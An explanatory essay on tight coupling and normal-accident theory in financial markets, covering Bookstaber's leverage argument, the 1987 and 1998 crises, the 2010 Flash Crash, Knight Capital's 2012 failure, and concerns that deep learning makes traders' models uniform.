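# Tight coupling, algorithmic trading and AI in financial markets

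## What is tight coupling, and what did Bookstaber say it does to markets?

Tight coupling is a link between parts of a system so fast and rigid that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. The term comes from the study of industrial accidents. The American sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents on it in the 1980s, with nuclear and chemical plants in mind. In 2007 Richard Bookstaber, a Wall Street risk manager, used the theory to explain why financial markets crash. Writers have since applied the concept to algorithmic trading, in which software decides on or sends orders without a person approving each one, and to failures such as the Flash Crash of 2010 and the collapse of the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. The use of AI in trading has revived interest in the concept. It has also raised a separate worry that AI will make market participants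 too much alike.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Perrow came to the subject by writing a position paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999; first edition 1984) describes systems along two dimensions. One is how far their parts have complex interactions, which are sequences of events that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see or understand. The opposite is a linear interaction, which is expected, as on an assembly line. Linear interactions predominate in all systems, even nuclear plants, so systems differ in degree.

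His example is the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which was sailing up the Mississippi near New Orleans when it grazed a sunken wreck. Some charts put the wreck in the wrong place, and it lay nearer the surface than they showed. The gash happened to open where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated into an explosive gas and a spark ignited it. The crew turned water hoses on the fire, which spread the oil. Later a trained fire crew came aboard and opened a door, and a series of explosions drove them back. Three small empty gas tanks stored just inside the door had blown up in the heat, but the fire crew blamed gas from the oil and gave up on that part of the ship. Nobody aboard could have known that a slight jar had linked the hull to the engine room through a pump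 shaft, because no designer had planned such a link.

The other dimension is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot wait while someone attends to it, the steps come in a fixed order, only one method produces the result, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or people. Designers must plan buffers and substitutes in advance, because there is hardly any room to improvise once something goes wrong. The two dimensions vary independently. Bookstaber gives the example of baking bread, which is tightly coupled but well understood. A university, in Perrow's scheme, is full of complex interactions, but a problem in one department can usually wait until somebody sorts it out.

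Perrow expects systems that are high in both properties to have what he calls normal accidents, or system accidents. "Normal" describes the character of the system, not how often the accidents happen. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he writes. He contrasts these with component failure accidents. According to Psych Safety's summary of *Normal Accidents*, the difference is whether the designers anticipated how the failures would interact. If a crane's cable snaps and the load falls on a boiler, the result may be dreadful, but it is a component failure accident because everyone on the site could have predicted what would follow. A system accident requires several failures, often trivial ones, that combine in a way nobody had thought of.

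That is why Perrow rejected the usual engineering assumption that adding another safeguard must make a system safer. A backup is another part that can fail and can interact with the rest of the system in unforeseen ways. He cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who had found that redundant components were both the main defence against failures in nuclear plants and the main source of them. Safeguards also change behaviour. Collins, in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, gives the example of ships' radar. Captains who had once crept through fog or stopped began to speed through it, and collisions increased as more ships carried radar. These examples don't prove that safety devices do net harm, and Perrow himself credits air traffic control with having reduced both complexity and coupling through better organisation and technical fixes.

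### Bookstaber's argument

Perrow's first edition did not discuss financial markets, and his 1999 afterword discusses them only briefly (Min and Borch (2022), *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*). Bookstaber wrote about them at greater length in *A Demon of Our Own Design*, which came out in April 2007, a few months before the credit crisis began. Its eighth chapter is titled "Complexity, Tight Coupling, and Normal Accidents". Before writing the book, Bookstaber had earned a doctorate in economics at MIT, gone to Wall Street in 1984 to design and trade derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else), and then run market risk at Morgan Stanley and firm-wide risk at Salomon Brothers.

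He starts from a puzzle. In the opening chapter, *The Paradox of Market Risk*, which the broadcaster VPM has published, Bookstaber observes that the real economy had become steadier, with American output varying about half as much from year to year as it had 50 years earlier, while financial crises had become worse and more frequent. If the economy was not the source of the danger, he reasons, the markets must be, and he finds the cause in what people usually count as progress: faster trading, global integration, better information and a profusion of new instruments. (The calm in the real economy ended within a year or so of publication, in a recession that began in the financial system. That spoils the statistic but hardly hurts the argument.)

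In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in October 2007, which a magazine printed as *Fighting Demons* (2008), Bookstaber gave two reasons why new financial instruments make markets complex. First, many derivatives respond unevenly, so a small move in the market barely changes their value on one occasion and changes it a great deal on another. Second, they link assets that have no natural connection. Banks had packed subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit, into the same securities as ordinary corporate bonds. Once investors started to sell or hedge those securities, the bonds of a sound energy company moved in step with bad home loans.

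Bookstaber thinks complexity alone is manageable if there is time to look into a problem and step in, but tight coupling takes that time away. In passages of the book that the blogger HKO reproduces, he adds a dilemma about control. People have to run a tightly coupled system by set procedures because there is no time for anything else, but to handle the surprises of a complex system, they need the freedom to depart from those procedures. These requirements conflict when a system is both complex and tightly coupled.

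### How leverage couples a market

In markets, tight coupling comes from any mechanical rule that triggers selling when prices fall. Bookstaber regards leverage, the ratio of an investor's assets to the investor's own money, as the most common source. Suppose a fund holds $1,000 of assets, bought with $100 of its own money and $900 of borrowed money. Its leverage is ten to one, the most its lenders allow. If prices fall by 2%, the assets are worth $980. The fund still owes $900, so it has only $80 of its own money left, and its leverage has risen to more than twelve to one without any action by the manager. With $80 the fund can hold only $800 of assets, so it has to sell $180 worth, nine times the $20 it lost.

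A fund that must hold its leverage at L sells L − 1 dollars of assets for each dollar it loses. That is nothing if it has not borrowed, one dollar at two-to-one leverage, and 19 dollars at twenty to one. *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (2015) points out that a cap on borrowing is sensible for each investor and lender, but across a whole market it forces everyone to sell into a falling price. Perrow worried about safety devices of this kind.

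How the sales affect other holders depends on liquidity, the ease with which an asset can be sold quickly without moving its price much. The funds' own sales use up liquidity when they need it most. Suppose funds like this one hold $10 billion in total, so the 2% fall makes them sell $1.8 billion. If each billion sold lowers the price by 0.5%, their selling lowers it by another 0.9%, the next round is smaller still, and the selling dies away. If buyers have withdrawn and each billion lowers the price by 1.5%, the same selling lowers it by 2.7%, more than the initial fall.

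The cycle therefore needs buyers to be scarce. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. II* (2026) simulates two linked markets with leveraged holders who face margin calls, which are lenders' demands for more collateral. A direct shock set off a fire sale among these holders, but stress that arrived only from the other market did not. In that case, they raised the measured stress by 0.0004, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Prices in the model keep returning to fundamental value, so a forced seller can always sell at close to that value and losses stay small. This suggests that leverage is dangerous when no one is willing or able to buy at a discount, a condition Bookstaber tacitly assumes.

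### Two cases: 1987 and 1998

Bookstaber jokes in the first chapter that he did not quite cause the two great crises of the late twentieth century but was "in the vicinity". At Morgan Stanley, he took part in the trading that helped bring down the market in October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost more than 20% in a day. He found little in the news to explain the crash beyond some negative statements from Washington and difficulties with merger deals.

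He blames portfolio insurance, a computer-driven strategy meant to limit large investors' losses by selling shares, or futures on a share index, as prices fell. In one simple version of the rule, an investor who has $100 million and wants never to drop below $90 million keeps five times the difference, $50 million, in shares. If shares fall by 10%, the portfolio is worth $95 million, the difference shrinks to $5 million, and the rule allows only $25 million in shares. The investor now holds $45 million in shares and must sell $20 million. The investor has not borrowed any money, but the arithmetic is the same as the leveraged fund's, with sales at four times the loss. One investor can follow such a rule without harm, but when many do, each one's sales push prices down and trigger more sales by the others.

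Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund with very high leverage that nearly failed in 1998. Russia's default on its debt that August set off the crisis, although LTCM had little money in Russia. Bookstaber (2009) explains how the crisis reached the fund in *Testimony of Richard Bookstaber*, which he gave to a House subcommittee in September 2009. Other investors had borrowed heavily to hold Russian debt. When that market failed, they needed cash but could not sell their Russian bonds, so they sold other assets, including Danish mortgage bonds. LTCM had also borrowed to hold large positions in those other markets, and their fall brought it close to failure. The crisis spread from Russia to Denmark because the same investors held bonds in both countries, not because of any economic link that mattered here. Bookstaber also gives an example from 1980, when the silver price collapsed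 and the Hunt family of Texas sold cattle to meet margin calls on their silver.

The LTCM story shows tight coupling and complex interactions working together, so it fits Perrow's theory better. Bookstaber told the House in 2007 that regulators had no data on who held what and with how much borrowed money, so nobody could map how one failure might spread or properly learn from earlier crises. The same lack of data also limits his own reconstruction, as an insider, of how the crisis spread from Moscow to Copenhagen.

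### Simpler instruments, less leverage

Bookstaber wants fewer and simpler financial instruments and less borrowing. He told the House Committee on Financial Services that a market built this way would better survive events nobody can anticipate (*Systemic Risk*, 2008). His example is the cockroach, which escapes danger by running from any puff of air. This rule is crude and never the best for a particular setting, but it has worked for hundreds of millions of years. Fridson (2017), in a review of *A Demon of Our Own Design*, admires the book but asks who would decide which innovations to discard, and how that person would compel global firms to comply when they earn their best margins on new products.

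In *The Paradox of Market Risk*, Bookstaber warns that more regulation may be compounding the risk because, as Perrow argued, rules added to a complex system make it more complex. He also told Congress that "the markets require regulation", because a firm that borrows more or launches a new product makes a crisis likelier for everyone without compensating anyone for the added risk. His doubt is about rules that allow leverage and complexity to keep growing. In 2007 he asked for direct limits on both, and for a power to interrupt a crisis with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too far too fast. He credited circuit breakers with stopping the selling in 1987, but formal ones cannot have done so, since exchanges adopted them only after that crash. The 1998 crisis is better evidence for intervention, because the Federal Reserve brought together a group of banks that ended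 the forced sales. In July 2009 he told a Senate subcommittee that regulators should collect data on hedge funds' positions and have the authority to make the funds cut leverage.

### Perrow's objection

After 2008, several sociologists interpreted the financial crisis as a normal accident. Palmer and Maher (2010), in *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, treat the wave of mortgage defaults as the failed component and argue that complexity and coupling spread the failure beyond the control of bankers or officials. Replying in the same volume, Perrow (2010), in *The meltdown was not an accident*, accepts that the system was complex and tightly coupled but denies that this caused the crisis. He argues that financial elites knew the risks they were imposing on their firms, their clients and the public, and reshaped the rules to suit themselves. He calls this "knowing malfeasance",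 a phrase quoted in an Econlib review of the volume. In his account, complexity made it easier for them to deceive others, and coupling spread the damage.

The objection rests on a condition that people who borrow Perrow's theory tend to leave out. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) defines a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to play safe and the system fails anyway. Before 2008, risk assessors inside the firms, government agencies and investors such as Warren Buffett gave warnings for years, but the firms were making too much money to listen. The condition also leads Perrow to exclude Chernobyl, which Bookstaber uses as an example of a complex system running out of control.

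This objection weakens Bookstaber's broadest claim, that virtually all the financial mishaps of recent decades had their roots in the structure of markets. Market structure is at best a partial explanation for 2008, and Bookstaber came close to saying so himself. He told the House in 2009 that the banks' swollen stocks of mortgage securities were visible to anyone, and he blamed the failure to reduce them on "sheer stupidity or collective management failure" rather than on faulty risk models. The objection also makes "normal accident" a doubtful label for markets in general, where people take on leverage knowingly and for profit. Bookstaber had seen this difficulty, and he remarks in his book that traders, unlike plant operators, may gain from complexity and will exploit it.

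Perrow's essay does not undermine Bookstaber's account of how losses spread. Perrow concedes that tight coupling let the failures of 2008 cascade, and forced selling works the same way whether the first loss comes from fraud, a foreign default or bad luck. The two men disagree about what to do. If the cause was misconduct by people who understood the risks, simpler instruments would limit the damage but would not prevent the misconduct.

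## What did the 2010 Flash Crash and the 2012 Knight Capital failure show?

In the Flash Crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and ruined the firm. Perrow's theory of normal accidents fits the Flash Crash fairly well but Knight's failure badly, although tight coupling explains why Knight's mistake was so expensive.

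### The Flash Crash, step by step

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated the crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects their joint documents, including the main one, published on 30 September 2010. In the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010), an SEC adviser who worked on the inquiry, explains how the staff reached their findings.

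Worries about Greek debt had already pushed shares down that day. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The sale, worth $4.1 billion, was meant to protect the company against a fall in the shares it owned. The company used an algorithm that kept its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

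Such a rule assumes that a busy market can absorb more selling, which was not true that afternoon. According to Berman, standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40, while trading volume was rising fast. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), an analysis by the company that runs the E-mini market, reports about 74,000 contracts traded between 2:30 and 2:35 and 248,000 between 2:40 and 2:45. At nine per cent of volume, the algorithm's target more than tripled, from roughly 6,600 contracts to 22,300, while buy orders were shrinking.

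Some of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to hold very little at any time. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko and colleagues, 2017) found that these firms first bought contracts from the big sellers, then competed with them to sell. They also passed contracts rapidly among themselves, and each pass counted as volume. If traders pass 1,000 contracts around ten times, an algorithm set to sell 9% of volume counts 10,000 contracts and sells another 900, even though no one has bought the contracts to hold. High-frequency traders had behaved the same way on the previous three days, so their ordinary strategy was enough to make the fall worse.

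Within about four minutes of 2:40, orders to buy had fallen to roughly 1,000 contracts, and the E-mini dropped 5% in five minutes. According to *Flash Crash Conference*, a May 2011 speech by Durkin, CME's chief operating officer, the E-mini lost 12.75 points, more than 1%, in half a second at the end of the fall. The final six points were lost in five thousandths of a second, when stop orders (standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level) triggered the sale of about 400 contracts.

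At 2:45:28 CME's software stopped trading for five seconds because further stop orders would have pushed the price outside a permitted range. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The market reopened slightly higher and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

Many shares kept falling after the futures had turned. Algorithms that trade on price gaps between futures and shares had already carried the decline from one market to the other. Then the firms that normally stand ready to buy shares withdrew. They told SEC staff in interviews that summer that prices had moved so fast that the firms hit their limits on losses, positions and risk, and that they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data error. Berman gives the example of Procter & Gamble, whose shares were down 23% when buyers across the whole market could not come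 up with about $25 million to buy them. A minute later the shares were down 36%, and within five minutes they had risen by more than 25%. Shares in the consulting company Accenture traded at one cent almost two and a half minutes after the turn in futures. Stock exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

### The dispute over the cause

CME denied that the mutual fund's order was to blame. According to its reply to the regulators (CME Group, 2010), the order made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, less than 9% of the volume while it ran, and less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. The fund sold more than half of the contracts while the price was rising.

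The first two figures prove little, because the algorithm's target was 9% and its share would have stayed near that level however much damage it did. Comparing the order with the waiting buy orders is more useful, and its 75,000 contracts were five times what buyers were offering to take at 2:40. The third figure is harder to dismiss, because it means that other participants did more than 95% of the selling in the worst stretch. Berman replies that the order worked indirectly, by changing what other traders did over several minutes. That is plausible, but it makes the order a trigger at most. The market also absorbed the second half of the order while prices rose, so the order's size cannot explain the crash without the shortage of buyers.

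CME instead blamed the stock market's many trading venues, each with its own safeguards. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a falling share, orders went to other venues that might have had fewer buyers. The firms that SEC staff interviewed said these slowdowns had worried them but had not stopped them from trading. CME also suggested that high-frequency traders had helped to hold the market up. The SEC's data on share trading don't support that. Seventeen such firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the dollar volume, took about as much liquidity as they provided, became net sellers before 2:45 and traded much less afterwards. Berman found no support for the opposite view, that high-frequency traders had forced the market down.

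Aldrich and colleagues (2017), whose work Min and Borch report, gave delayed price feeds a larger role in the crash than the regulators had. Trading firms buy fast feeds directly from each exchange and compare them with a slower public feed that combines data from all the exchanges. On 6 May the New York exchange's direct feeds ran only about 0.008 seconds late on average, but for several shares its data reached the public feed more than 20 seconds late. The two feeds then showed different prices, and many firms' software stopped trading as a precaution.

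The joint report concluded that these pauses did not play "a dominant role". Berman's reason is that most firms that supply liquidity trade on the direct feeds. That reason is not sufficient, because a firm that trades on a direct feed can still stop when the slower feed contradicts it. The interviews are stronger evidence, since the firms mostly gave other reasons for withdrawing. Late share data are also a poor explanation for the shortage of E-mini buyers, which had been developing on a different exchange since the morning.

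In 2015, Fox Business reported in *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest* that the CFTC now believed a futures trader, Navinder Sarao, had contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to spoofing, which means placing orders with no intention of trading, to mislead others. CME Group (2015) responded that both it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. That is a generous reading of the regulators' work, since Berman says the shortage of buyers began in E-mini futures and reached shares afterwards.

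The Flash Crash is hard to explain partly because the evidence is limited. SEC staff needed three months to assemble the order data for shares. Parts of the crash took milliseconds, but staff analysed the data minute by minute because they could not reliably reconstruct anything finer.

The better evidence that the Flash Crash was a normal accident is how it unfolded. A rule meant to make selling gentle made it faster, and firms' safety limits removed buyers the market needed. The sell order, the hot-potato trading, the limits and the late data could all have contributed, but this is weaker evidence because almost any event with disputed causes can be described that way.

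### Precautions that fail together

Each firm that withdrew had good reason. Trading on false prices can bankrupt a firm, and a loss limit is useless if the firm ignores it. Min and Borch argue that such precautions can still destabilise a market when many firms take them at the same time. Their study draws on 189 interviews with people in the markets between 2017 and 2020, and on fieldwork at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that uses a machine-learning system to trade futures.

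The research began with the question of whether trading firms could become high-reliability organisations, which run a dangerous technology for long periods with few serious failures through their practices and culture. Researchers developed this idea by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and firefighting, and it is the main alternative to Perrow's more pessimistic view. Staff in such organisations look for small failures and report them, distrust easy explanations, and let whoever knows most about a problem take charge, regardless of rank.

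Tyler Capital came close to this ideal. In February 2017 a ship's dragging anchor cut both of the transatlantic cables that the firm used to watch its system in Illinois. The cable company had laid them far apart so that no single accident would break both. Trading continued normally because the system sat next to the computers of the exchange, CME, which offered the firm a slower way to monitor it. The head of trading judged that inadequate and used the kill switch, a control that cancels a trader's outstanding orders and cuts it off from the market. Min and Borch observe that most firms do this only when they face heavy losses. The decision still took nearly half an hour, a long time given that Knight ruined itself in 45 minutes.

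If many firms behaved this prudently at once, the market would lose its buyers. Stop orders can also trigger one another, as portfolio insurers' sales did in 1987, and no firm can see the others' stop orders until they trigger. This happened in the last six points of the E-mini's fall, which took five milliseconds.

The argument that careful firms can hurt a market together is convincing for limits and stop orders, since firms told the SEC that their limits had made them withdraw. It is weaker for data checks, whose importance is still disputed. The fieldwork at Tyler Capital shows how a careful firm protects itself, but the evidence of collective harm comes mostly from a single event, the 2010 Flash Crash.

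As one remedy, Min and Borch suggest requiring market makers, firms that agree to quote prices in return for privileges from an exchange, to stay in the market. When they wrote, the London Stock Exchange required its derivatives market makers to be present for only half of a normal trading day, and CME's Amsterdam exchange excused them in extreme volatility. A stricter duty would keep some buyers in a falling market, but it would also force firms to trade on prices they believe to be wrong. Min and Borch accept that any such duty must still let firms use the kill switch.

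Regulators chose to replace separate private pauses with common ones. The market-wide circuit breakers of 2010 would have halted trading only after a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which was down about 9% at its lowest on 6 May. Within months the SEC approved a trial rule that paused any share in the S&P 500 if it moved 10% within five minutes, and it later extended the rule to about a thousand large companies and some index funds. Durkin objected that halting shares one at a time would leave traders unable to work out the value of an index, adding to the uncertainty that drives buyers away. Since 2013 the exchanges have confined each share to a moving band of prices, with a pause if it stays at the edge. The first market-wide halt now comes at a fall of 7%, which would have stopped trading on 6 May.

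### Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to 2003, when Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again.

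In July 2012 Knight updated its router for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. This was safe only if the update replaced the old code on every server. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last, and nobody checked the work.

On the morning of 1 August, Knight's computers sent staff 97 e-mails before the market opened at 9:30, each with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, the eighth server ran Power Peg. Because Power Peg no longer had a working counter, it kept sending orders long after the customers' orders had been filled. From 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it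 did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced the limit and the monitoring screen did not show it. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Technicians searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to run Power Peg too. Knight lost more than $460 million, and a competitor soon acquired it.

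Regulators had foreseen this sort of failure. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010 with its main requirements taking effect in July 2011, obliges brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, and orders beyond a preset limit on the firm's capital, before they reach an exchange. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that it complied. But they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router went wrong. The chief executive then signed an annual certificate which, through a drafting error, stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule rather than that it complied.

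### Normal accident or poor management?

Some features of the Knight case match Perrow's theory. The abandoned code, the moved counter, the reused flag and the missed server were small faults, none dangerous alone, that combined after nine years. The technicians misunderstood what they were seeing and made the problem worse, much like the fire crew on Perrow's tanker.

But Knight does not meet Perrow's condition that everyone has tried hard to play safe. The SEC found that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the update could have prevented the event. Knight had no such procedure for the router, and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices, which cost it nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without considering whether its other systems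 could send bad orders.

"Poor management" is the better description of Knight's failure, because the law already required an automatic limit on the firm's total position, and such a limit would have contained the damage from any fault in the router, even one nobody had imagined. Tight coupling accounts for the size of the loss, since a clerk who misread 212 orders could not have made 4 million trades before someone noticed. A check by a second technician would have caught the missed server but might not have caught the next fault, and hindsight makes the missing check look more obvious than it may have seemed at the time. The enforcement order also presents the case against Knight, which settled without admitting or denying the findings.

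Coupling inside a firm is also easier to loosen. Knight controlled every step between a customer's order and the exchange, and it bore the loss, so it had the power and the incentive to install a limit or a kill switch. If it had disconnected the router at 9:35, the market would have lost a system that normally handled about 1% of trading. In the Flash Crash, the links ran between firms, and no firm controlled them. Many firms disconnected themselves, which left Procter & Gamble's shares without buyers. Stopping everyone at once required an authority above the firms. CME had that authority over the E-mini, which trades on a single exchange. Nobody used such a power over shares that afternoon, and each stock exchange followed its own rules.

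## Why would deep learning make markets more fragile?

The algorithms behind the failures of 2010 and 2012 followed rules that people had written, whereas deep learning derives rules from data. A deep neural network passes its inputs through several layers of simple calculations joined by adjustable weights, and training changes the weights until the outputs fit past data. The network may predict well, but it is usually hard to say why it made a particular prediction.

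Gary Gensler chaired the CFTC when it investigated the Flash Crash, and later chaired the SEC. Between the two posts he taught at MIT, where he wrote *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* with Lily Bailey, then a student there. Gensler and Bailey (2020) argue that broad adoption of deep learning may make finance more uniform and more interconnected, and leave gaps in regulation. Uniformity, also called monoculture, means that participants use the same or similar data, models or suppliers, which makes their decisions correlated. The feared result is herding, in which many participants trade the same way at the same time.

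### Five pathways to systemic risk

Vereckey, in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*, lists five ways deep learning could make markets more fragile: data, model design, regulation, algorithmic coordination and user interfaces. Data are a risk because large datasets tend to end up with a few owners. For example, Intercontinental Exchange came to dominate American mortgage data by buying three companies (Axios, *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis*, 2023). Gensler and Bailey expect models built on the same datasets to make "highly correlated predictions". They also point out that newer data, such as smartphone records, don't go back far enough to cover a full financial cycle. Every model that relies on such data would therefore be trained without examples of a crisis.

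Firms can end up with similar models because few people know how to build them, and those who do often trained together. The precedent is the financial sector's reliance on three credit rating agencies before 2008. User interfaces could also make customers behave alike. If many investors take advice from similar chatbots, they may buy or sell an asset at the same time, even if the firms that run the chatbots trade differently on their own accounts.

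Regulation can make matters worse in two ways. Lightly regulated start-ups may adopt deep learning faster than banks, which would shift activity to the firms that supervisors see least. Strict rules about acceptable models could also push firms towards the same designs or the same few large suppliers. Algorithmic coordination is a separate danger because it doesn't require the models to be alike at the start. Models at different firms may react to one another and converge on a common strategy without any person agreeing to it.

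Gensler and Bailey worry about opacity because supervisors may recognise coordination only after it has happened, and may struggle to establish who was at fault. They don't expect better explanations to solve the problem. "If deep learning predictions were explainable, they wouldn't be used in the first place," they write, as quoted by Axios. Their point is that firms pay for these models to find patterns that people cannot.

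### Uniformity is not tight coupling

Neither the paper's abstract nor Vereckey's summary mentions Perrow or tight coupling. The paper's central idea is uniformity, or how alike market participants are, whereas tight coupling concerns how fast trouble passes between them. Knight Capital's failure involved coupling without uniformity, because no other broker had its abandoned code. Reliance on the rating agencies involved uniformity without much speed, since investors accumulated the same misjudged securities over years. The portfolio insurers of 1987 had both, because they followed similar rules and each one's sales soon triggered the others'. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) also lists model uniformity and speed as separate features of AI that could amplify a crisis.

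Gensler and Bailey's "interconnectedness" is closer to coupling, but it includes cases in which nothing passes between firms. In an interview in *On AI in Finance*, Gensler (2026) imagined thousands of banks and insurers relying on one or two dominant language models. If a supplier went offline, all its customers would lose service at once, even though no bank had passed the problem to another.

A trading halt can interrupt a chain of forced sales and give lenders time to find buyers. But if investors are selling because similar models have given them the same forecast, they will probably still want to sell when trading resumes.

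### What correlation does to a crowd

A simple calculation shows why uniformity matters even if each trader is cautious. Suppose n traders each take a position that varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Purchases count as positive and sales as negative. Let r be the correlation between any two traders' positions. The variance of the total is the sum of n individual variances, each equal to 1, and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to r. The total therefore has a standard deviation of

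√(n + n(n − 1)r).

With 100 unrelated traders, r is 0 and the typical imbalance is 10, because most of the buying and selling cancels out. With r at 0.3 it is about 55, so the rest of the market must take the other side of an imbalance five and a half times as large, although no trader has taken a bigger position. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice between two traders, raises the typical imbalance from 10 to 14.

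Adding more traders doesn't solve the problem. The imbalance per trader shrinks towards zero as their number grows if they are unrelated, but if they are correlated, it never falls below the square root of their correlation, r, which is about 0.55 when r is 0.3. Making traders less alike reduces the imbalance without removing it. Cutting r from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the total imbalance for 100 traders from 55 to 33. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) similarly conclude that when many AI agents (systems that carry out a chain of actions by themselves) share one underlying model, part of the risk cannot be diversified away.

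The formula does not account for time. An imbalance spread over a month may attract buyers who would not appear within five minutes, so the damage also depends on coupling and liquidity. Correlated trading can also be useful, since prices should fall quickly if everyone has correctly understood bad news. In the simulated market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), more capable models behaved more alike, which helped prices when their shared information was sound but was a liability when it was false.

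### Would competing firms build the same model?

The whole calculation depends on r, which Gensler and Bailey do not estimate. They only hypothesize about what may happen as deep learning spreads. Angelo Calvello rejects their hypothesis in Institutional Investor's *SEC’s AI-Driven Market Risk Worries*. He argues that even two firms using the same type of network on the same problem would build different models, because they would choose different data, prepare them differently and retrain at different times. Firms also have a good reason to want different models, since a trading signal loses its value once competitors trade on it.

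Calvello co-founded an investment firm that uses deep learning, so he has a stake in the answer. His better argument is that traditional quantitative funds are already alike because they use similar price data and a few decades-old methods. He blames this similarity for the "quant quake" of August 2007, when many of them suffered sudden losses together. Replacing their models with neural networks might make the market more diverse. But the example also counts against him, because those funds had the same reason to be different and, by his own account, ended up alike anyway.

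Competition may make trading programs more alike. In the speech *Monsters in the deep*, Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, imagines a trading program called Val that estimates what assets are really worth. If Val outperforms people, investors move their money to it and human traders leave. Hall had seen something similar early in his career, when he raced other traders to react to American employment figures, a contest he thinks no sensible person now expects to win. Once firms agree on the best design and can process all the available data, nobody has much reason to fund an alternative.

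As more money follows the same strategy, profits fall and firms need more leverage to keep up their returns. Uniformity therefore leads to tight coupling, because the extra borrowing later forces firms to sell. Hall compares this with the years before LTCM's near-failure, when banks and hedge funds were hiring mathematicians to pursue the same kinds of trade.

Hall calls his expectation of greater correlation an intuition, and thinks AI might increase diversity at first. In 2024 he cited a Dutch regulator's survey, which found that trading firms mostly used simple regression methods rather than neural networks. The incentive to differ is probably strongest in trading. A bank gains less from an unusual credit-scoring model or customer chatbot, and may prefer a product that its supervisor already knows.

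### Do similar models give similar answers?

Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023) tested part of the argument in a Bank of England staff working paper, *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*. They trained sets of models that differed only in details such as the size of a layer or the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines the network's starting point. One set predicted which of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan would default, and others predicted the daily share returns of 75 large British companies.

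The researchers scored each pair of models for similarity from 0 to 100. After they adjusted for differences in settings, the credit models averaged 74 for predictions and 53 for explanations, meaning the importance each model gave to its inputs. Each scale runs from the least similar pair in the set to the most similar, so a score of 74 doesn't mean that two models agreed about 74% of customers, and the two averages can't be compared directly. The credit models may also have agreed because models that have learned little beyond the average tend to agree. They were right only 78% to 80% of the time, and predicting that nobody would default would have been right 78% of the time.

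The share experiment is more relevant to herding. Kumar and colleagues tested models on data from 2005 and 2006, then tested models trained on pre-crisis data on data from July 2007 to December 2008. They linked two models if the correlation between their predictions was in the top quarter of pairs. In a set that mixed two network designs, the average model had links to 24% of the others before the crisis and 59% during it. The size of that jump is hard to interpret, because the top-quarter rule should keep the figure near 25% in any period. Their other measure, the similarity score for predictions, rose by only three or four points.

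Shares also tend to fall together in a crisis, so the models may have agreed more because their inputs had become more alike. The market would face the same one-sided selling whatever the reason. If the finding holds, an estimate of r from a calm period will be too low for a crisis.

The experiment supports Gensler and Bailey's claim about shared data, and it weakens Calvello's claim that differences in settings and architecture make a monoculture unlikely. Every model in a set was trained on the same dataset, so the experiment does not test the choice of data, which is Calvello's main source of variety.

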